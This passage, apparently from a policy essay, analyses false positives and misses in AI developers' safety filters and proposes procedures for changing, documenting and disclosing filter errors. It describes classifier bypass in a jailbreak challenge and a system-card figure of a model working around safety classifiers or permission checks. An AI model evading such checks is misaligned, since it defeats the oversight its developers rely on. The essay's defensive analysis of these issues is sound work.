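Critics said that the launch filters blocked routine work and reacted to a request's subject instead of its purpose. Anthropic had announced that its biology filters would do this. Lee's report suggested that the cybersecurity filters did too, and CSO Online noted that, if wider testing confirmed his results, the classifiers might be detecting security requests in general. One person's trial on launch day can't show how often this happened, but Anthropic's later description of the cybersecurity filter supports Lee, because it includes blocking requests that are clearly about security and might well be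 defensive.

Judging a request's purpose is sometimes impossible. OpenAI gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone preparing a patch or an attack. A question about a blood test, by contrast, differs from weapons research in content as well as purpose. The best evidence for the critics on this point is Anthropic's August update, which let most such questions through. This suggests that the launch filter had been much broader than necessary. The new filter still classifies requests by subject, though more finely, and sends a virologist's research to an Opus model whatever her reasons.

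An anonymous biologist made the fullest case against the biology block in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, while Fable 5 was offline. The biologist complained that the filter blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and suspected that a history of interest in biology alone could lead to refusals on every subject. The post gives no examples of such refusals, but they are plausible because the filter also checks the model's memory of earlier conversations.

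Anthropic replied that the alternative to a broad filter was to delay the model by weeks or months. The dates fit this claim. Fable 5 launched on June 9 and got its narrower biology filter on August 7, 59 days later. The model was offline for 19 of those days, so launching early gave users in other fields about 40 more days of access than waiting for the narrower filter would have. Live use may also have shortened the work of narrowing the filter, because Anthropic planned to use stored traffic to find false positives.

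The argument still leaves out a middle course. Anthropic could perhaps have exempted health and coursework questions before launch, when it was already moving staff to work on cyber safeguards. The argument also can't explain why the filter still blocked most professional biology in November, five months after launch. The case for that block depends on Anthropic's other argument, that failing to catch a dangerous biology request could be catastrophic.

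The evidence for a catastrophic risk is harder to check. Anthropic says its assessments found that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor, and it cites a US intelligence report that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs. The virus-shell test shows scientific ability, but Anthropic calls shell assembly the simplest viral trait to predict in that setting. The company also concluded in September that the more capable Mythos 5.1 did not reach the next risk tier in its safety policy.

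The biologist objected that outsiders can't inspect the tests behind these claims, and asked what a multiple-choice virology exam has to do with biological risk. The biologist also cited errors in BioMysteryBench, a public test of data analysis that Anthropic released, as a sign of poor quality. One question asks which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes appear to be from a mouse. The biologist checked the test only briefly and admits that some of the criticisms may be mistaken. Even if all the criticisms are correct, they raise doubts about Anthropic's care in biology but don't show that its weapons tests are wrong.

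The deeper disagreement is about what limits biological progress. The biologist argues that experiments are slow however intelligent the model is, so capabilities will grow gradually and society will have time to respond. This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot could turn an amateur into a weapons maker overnight. It is less reassuring about the well-resourced groups that Anthropic worries about, because they may already have laboratories and staff. The published record therefore offers some support for strict limits on professional virology, but very little for blocking questions about blood tests.

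### OpenAI's rerouted users

OpenAI faced similar complaints in February 2026, when its cyber safeguards began sending some requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. In *Ask HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying user reports that Codex suddenly became slower and felt different on the afternoon of February 12. The user turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 had answered. The user could not tell from the log why the model had changed, because a correct flag, a classifier error and a routing bug would all leave the same entry. Another user, in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, complained that "false triggers" were locking people out of a model they had already been using.

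OpenAI acknowledged that its automated systems could flag harmless development work as risky. It expected the measures to affect a very small portion of traffic and said it was still calibrating its policies and classifiers. It planned to send rerouted users notices with a link to its identity check.

An identity check lets wrongly flagged users return to their work, but it doesn't correct the filter. A wrongly flagged programmer who verifies their identity stops complaining, and the classifier will make the same mistake with the next programmer. Developers should therefore record whether each user who verifies was flagged correctly, and retrain the classifier on the errors.

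### A procedure for changing a live filter

These cases suggest a procedure that works for most changes:

1. Write down the reason for the change, the error it should reduce and the rise in the other error that would be acceptable.
2. Test the old and new filters on the same fixed sets of harmful and harmless cases.
3. Run the new filter in shadow on live traffic.
4. Release it in stages.
5. Decide beforehand what would make you reverse it.
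6. Tell users what has changed and what the filter still blocks.

Where possible, the written reason should cover one change at a time. If the rules and the classifier have to change together, as they did in September, the developer can relabel its test cases under the new rules and score the old and new filters against both sets of labels. This shows how much of the improvement comes from the classifier.

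The developer should look at the cases in the fixed sets on which the two filters disagree. Suppose the old filter misses 100 of 2,000 known attacks and the new one misses 110. If the new filter misses the same 100 attacks plus ten more, the loss is probably real, because chance would produce a result that one-sided only about once in 500 tries. If it instead misses 60 attacks that the old filter caught and catches 50 that the old one missed, chance could easily explain the difference. Either way, someone should read the newly missed attacks, since one of them may be far more dangerous than the rest.

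A shadow run allows the same comparison on real traffic. The old and new filters may each flag 5,100 conversations a day but disagree on 2,000. The new filter would then stop 1,000 conversations that the old one let through, and let through 1,000 that the old one stopped. Reviewers should read a sample of both groups to check whether the new filter moves false positives from one profession to another.

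A developer can choose the users for each stage by a criterion such as account age instead of at random. In September, Anthropic restricted the editing of earlier messages to make its models harder to copy. It applied the restriction only to new accounts at first, which gave existing customers time to adapt their software. For a filter, random selection gives a better measurement, because new accounts probably differ from established ones.

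The conditions for reversing a change should depend on whether it tightened or loosened the filter. Users complain within hours when a filter becomes too strict, but the attackers who benefit from one that is too loose keep quiet. After loosening a filter, the developer should therefore keep running the old one without letting it block anything, and check the conversations that only the old one would have stopped. In the bell-curve example, raising the threshold until false flags fall from 5,000 to 700 a day releases about 4,300 conversations, ten of them harmful. About one in 430 of the released conversations is therefore harmful, compared with one in 200,000 of those the old filter let through, so a slower classifier and a few reviewers could find many of the harmful ones.

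An emergency may leave no time for some of these steps. While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic could not run its new classifier in shadow on live Fable traffic. It could have used requests stored between June 9 and June 12, but these covered only four weekdays, when many people were trying the model for the first time. A developer in this position can release the stricter filter at once and run the missing tests afterwards, but it should also set a date by which it will loosen the filter unless those tests justify keeping it.

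## Documenting known failure modes

A developer that tightens a filter in an emergency and plans to loosen it later should write down which harmless work the filter now blocks. Otherwise the engineer who returns to the filter three months later will have to find those errors again, probably through complaints.

Other people can use the same record, though they need different things from it. A reviewer who reads 96 flags a day can recognize a known error quickly if someone has described it. A blocked user wants to know whether the developer knows about the mistake and how to finish the job in the meantime. A programmer at a customer company needs to know how often the error occurs and what it looks like in the logs so her software can handle it. An outside auditor needs the sample behind each rate, and a regulator needs to know who is affected and how long the developer has left the error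 unfixed. The next engineer mainly needs the cause and a test that will fail if a new version brings the error back.

### A complete entry

Suppose hospital laboratories use a model to turn test results into reports for doctors, and the filter in the running example mistakes some of these reports for weapons work. A complete entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Request** | Laboratory software sends a patient's culture results and asks for a report to the doctor |
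| **Error** | False positive, since the October 2026 rules allow diagnostic work |
| **How often** | 84 of 1,200 reports (7%), drawn at random from 14 hospitals, November 2–15, 2026 |
| **Where it concentrates** | 78 of the 120 reports that name a pathogen on the government's list of dangerous agents (65%), and 6 of the other 1,080 (0.6%) |
| **Likely cause** | The pathogen's name near lines on growth and antibiotic resistance. Without those lines, 70 of the 78 pass |
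| **Who is affected** | Laboratory staff and their patients, with about 210 false flags in 3,000 reports a day |
| **Workaround** | For listed pathogens, a microbiologist fills in the standard template. Keep the resistance results |
| **Owner** | A named engineer on the biology filter team |
| **Dates** | Opened November 16, next review December 14 |
| **Proof of repair** | No flags in 300 new reports that name a listed pathogen, from hospitals that supplied no training data, while the filter still catches at least 285 of 300 known harmful requests |

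The overall rate of 7% would mislead almost everyone, because the filter stops two thirds of the reports on the most dangerous infections, which are probably the most urgent. For most reports, it is about as accurate as it is on other traffic.

The cause is only "likely" because deleting lines also shortens a report, which may itself lower the score. The engineer can check by deleting other lines of the same length. Deleting the resistance results would also get most reports past the filter, but the doctor needs them to choose an antibiotic, so the entry includes a warning against deleting them.

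If none of 300 independent reports were flagged, the true flag rate would probably be below about 1%. The engineer can't close the entry just by raising the threshold, because the filter must still catch harmful requests.

### What users and customers can find out

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page for programmers, contains several of these fields. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that the model's filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons sometimes blocks legitimate requests, and lists known triggers. These include Base64 (data encoded as text), git commit hashes (identifiers for saved versions of code) and long system prompts with complicated conditions. All can resemble attempts to hide a request. Anthropic advises programmers to leave such material out where they can, retry blocked requests with the older Sonnet 4, and log each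 block to look for patterns.

The page doesn't give the frequency of any of these errors, so a programmer can't tell whether it is worth removing commit hashes from her tool. Some of the advice also suits only certain users. Anthropic suggests that applications avoid biology if they don't need it, but a hospital laboratory does need it and would have to use the older model or ask for an exemption.

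Automatic retries help users finish their work, but they may also reduce complaints, because the software recovers before anyone notices the block. Anthropic could find many of these unreported blocks by looking for blocked requests that are sent again to Sonnet 4 within seconds. Someone would still have to read a sample, since an attacker's software may retry too.

Customers can use log fields to measure the problem themselves. OpenAI names the answering model in its request logs, so a customer can count how often GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.3-Codex. But the customer can't tell from the model's name why the replacement happened. If the log also gave the filter's name and version, the customer could match its own cases to a published entry.

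Benchmark footnotes can show how much blocked work affects performance. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, cites a footnote in Anthropic's September results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Cyber safeguards lowered Fable's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through typed commands, by 5.1 points. According to paddo, the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

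If blocked tasks scored zero, Fable's filter stopped about 5% of attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. If the fallback model completed some of the blocked tasks, the filter must have interfered with more than 5%. The footnote is therefore more informative than a percentage reduction in blocks, although the benchmark's tasks may be harder and longer than most users' work.

### Filter errors in system cards and safety reports

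Anthropic published advice on safety tests in November 2026. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company recommends measuring both how often models comply with harmful requests and how often they reject harmless ones. It also advises checking AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty, and documenting the settings so that others can repeat the test. Developers' accounts of their own filters only partly follow these recommendations.

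Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), on the stricter safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4, almost fully documents one false-positive problem. Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53% but raised false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic suggests that the classifier was probably blocking more general biology, and that adding harmless examples of advanced biology could help. It doesn't report whether this worked or how often the filter blocked harmless live traffic. In a companion report, Anthropic says only that it expects false positives to affect a narrow range of traffic.

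The block rates in the safeguards report are also easy to misread. The filter blocked 64.6% of a public set of questions related to dangerous knowledge, 72.3% of a virology test, and everything in an internal trial about planning an attack. The first two tests leave out the most dangerous questions, and Anthropic did not intend to block all the rest, so the lower rates do not necessarily indicate poor recall. Some of the blocks on those tests could be false positives.

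The recall and precision in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex system card imply that on the difficult test set, the cyber monitor wrongly flagged about 280 of the model's harmless answers for every 89 harmful ones it caught. Readers can't calculate the false-positive rate because OpenAI doesn't give the number of harmless answers in the set. If there were 1,000 for every 100 harmful answers, the rate would be 28%, and if there were 300, it would be 93%.

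Testers spent 2,151 hours looking for harmful material that OpenAI's monitor let through, and found 132 cases on which two experts agreed. OpenAI can now test later versions of the monitor on these cases. The card describes no comparable search for harmless work that the monitor stopped, even though OpenAI lists low precision among the remaining risks because false positives add to the review work and can delay the discovery of real attackers. Even a developer that cares only about security therefore has a reason to record false positives.

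The September system card for Fable 5.1 covers both errors, but it shows the block rates on defensive work only in charts and gives no sample sizes in the accompanying text. The card does give an upper limit for a different failure, reporting that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions during internal use. A similar figure for harmless sessions that the filter stopped would be useful to far more customers.

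The November updates leave similar gaps. Help Net Security reports a 55% drop in blocks for Fable 5.2 but gives no starting rate, so blocks could have fallen from 2% of sessions to 0.9%, or from 0.2% to 0.09%. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' "refusal boundaries" for high-risk requests after the models became less resistant to jailbreaks. The statement identifies the error and what OpenAI did about it, but users also need to know how many more harmless requests the models now refuse. For Gemini, Google DeepMind's research paper on cyber probes gives both error rates by type of traffic, but these were measured on test sets, not on the deployed filter.

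*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, describes a method that has Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after it answers. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

In the running example, a 1% rate would produce about 10,000 false flags a day. That would be too many for a filter that refuses requests but may be acceptable for choosing what to examine later. The 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier, so it doesn't count attacks that both classifiers miss. Claude also writes a one-sentence explanation for each assessment. A developer could use these explanations to group false flags by apparent cause, though people should check a sample because the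 explanations may be wrong.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

For misses, Anthropic has proposed a common way to record how serious each one is. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, published in July 2026, rates a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | The score rises when |
|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| **Breadth** | It works on more kinds of target and task |
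| **Ease of weaponization** | Turning it into an attack takes less effort and less skill with language models |
| **Discoverability** | Attackers can obtain it more easily |

The scores add up to a provisional level from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 immediately, however easy or well known it is. Anthropic can raise the provisional level but cannot lower it. It might raise the level, for example, if a narrow jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon.

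This rule makes it harder for a developer to play down an embarrassing discovery. But it doesn't help if the developer sets capability gain to zero at the start, so an outside reviewer should check that score first. A later assessment can also give a lower level once public tools catch up, as the Log4Shell example shows, so an undated entry could make an old jailbreak look far more dangerous than it is.

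Anthropic did not propose a matching scale for false positives. A developer could build one from similar axes: how much the user loses, how many kinds of work the error affects, how hard it is to work around, and whether the user can see it. The blocked laboratory reports would score high on loss and low on breadth. False positives triggered by commit hashes would score lower on loss but higher on breadth. An error the user cannot see, such as one caused by Fable 5's original hidden safeguard, would score higher than the same error shown with a notice.

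Without such a scale, developers may rank false positives by complaints, and errors in hospital software that runs overnight would come last.

### Openness and evasion

Attackers can use a public entry as instructions if it describes in detail how a filter was bypassed. In a public challenge that Anthropic describes in its 2025 safeguards report, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average. A published method would save the next attacker much of that time, though not all, since even people who already had answers to seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last one.

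False positives are much safer to publish. Attackers who read that commit hashes set off a filter can leave them out, but they could learn the same thing from a few refusals. Describing a repair too precisely is more dangerous. If a developer announces that its filter now passes anything laid out like a laboratory report, attackers will format their questions that way. The public version of the hospital entry should therefore omit which lines to delete, but it can include the error rates, the people affected and the workaround.

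In November, OpenAI (2026) went further than most developers by publishing a model card for a filter itself, an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. The card has sections on precision in live use, performance across demographic groups, the choice of the launch version, and known limitations. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) argues that this openness helps protect children, because platforms had relied on a few classifiers whose makers published little about how well they worked. With the evaluation details, platforms can use the classifier more effectively and improve it.

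Their argument is strong for a classifier that other companies run, because they must decide what to do with its flags. It applies less directly to a biology filter that only its developer runs, but customers still have to decide whether they can rely on the filtered model.

Developers have three main options:

| Approach | What blocked users learn | Who can check the developer's claims | Help for attackers |
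|---|---|---|---|
| **Full publication** | Causes, rates and workarounds | Anyone | Large for unrepaired misses, small for most false positives |
| **Publication by category** | Whether their kind of work is affected, and how often | Anyone can compare versions, but not examine cases | Small |
| **Disclosure to vetted auditors** | Nothing, unless the auditors publish results | The auditors | Small, unless the records leak |

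Publishing false-positive rates by category works best if the categories are narrow enough. A 7% rate for "clinical laboratory reports" would help a hospital decide whether to use the model, but a rate for "biology" would be less useful because it would also cover schoolwork and weapons research. Vetted auditors should see the individual cases behind these rates.

Misses should stay confidential until the developer has fixed them. Fixes can be quick. In 2025 Anthropic could train a new classifier against a reported jailbreak in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, although deployment sometimes took days. Attacks that exploit a fundamental weakness can take weeks or months to address, so the developer could publish their severity level and date of discovery but not the method.

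Developers should also give a reason for each omission, because readers otherwise can't tell why the material was left out. Anthropic removed three kinds of material from its 2025 safeguards report: company secrets, information useful to attackers, and preliminary analyses. OpenAI's published account of its cyber safeguards is likewise a summary of a longer internal report. Fear of evasion justifies removing information useful to attackers, but not withholding an unflattering false-positive rate.

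### Documentation duties

The legal duties Anthropic cites in the Fable 5.1 system card apply much more clearly to misses than to false positives. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it assesses and reduces systemic risks, to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and with the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. A jailbreak that provides help with weapons is plainly relevant to those risks, while wrongly blocked laboratory reports are relevant only indirectly, for instance if false alarms delay the discovery of an attacker.

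The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer because it requires error rates to be reported, though that duty may not cover AI safety filters. Even if it does, a developer could report only an overall rate, and a hospital could not tell from it that the filter blocks two thirds of its most urgent reports.
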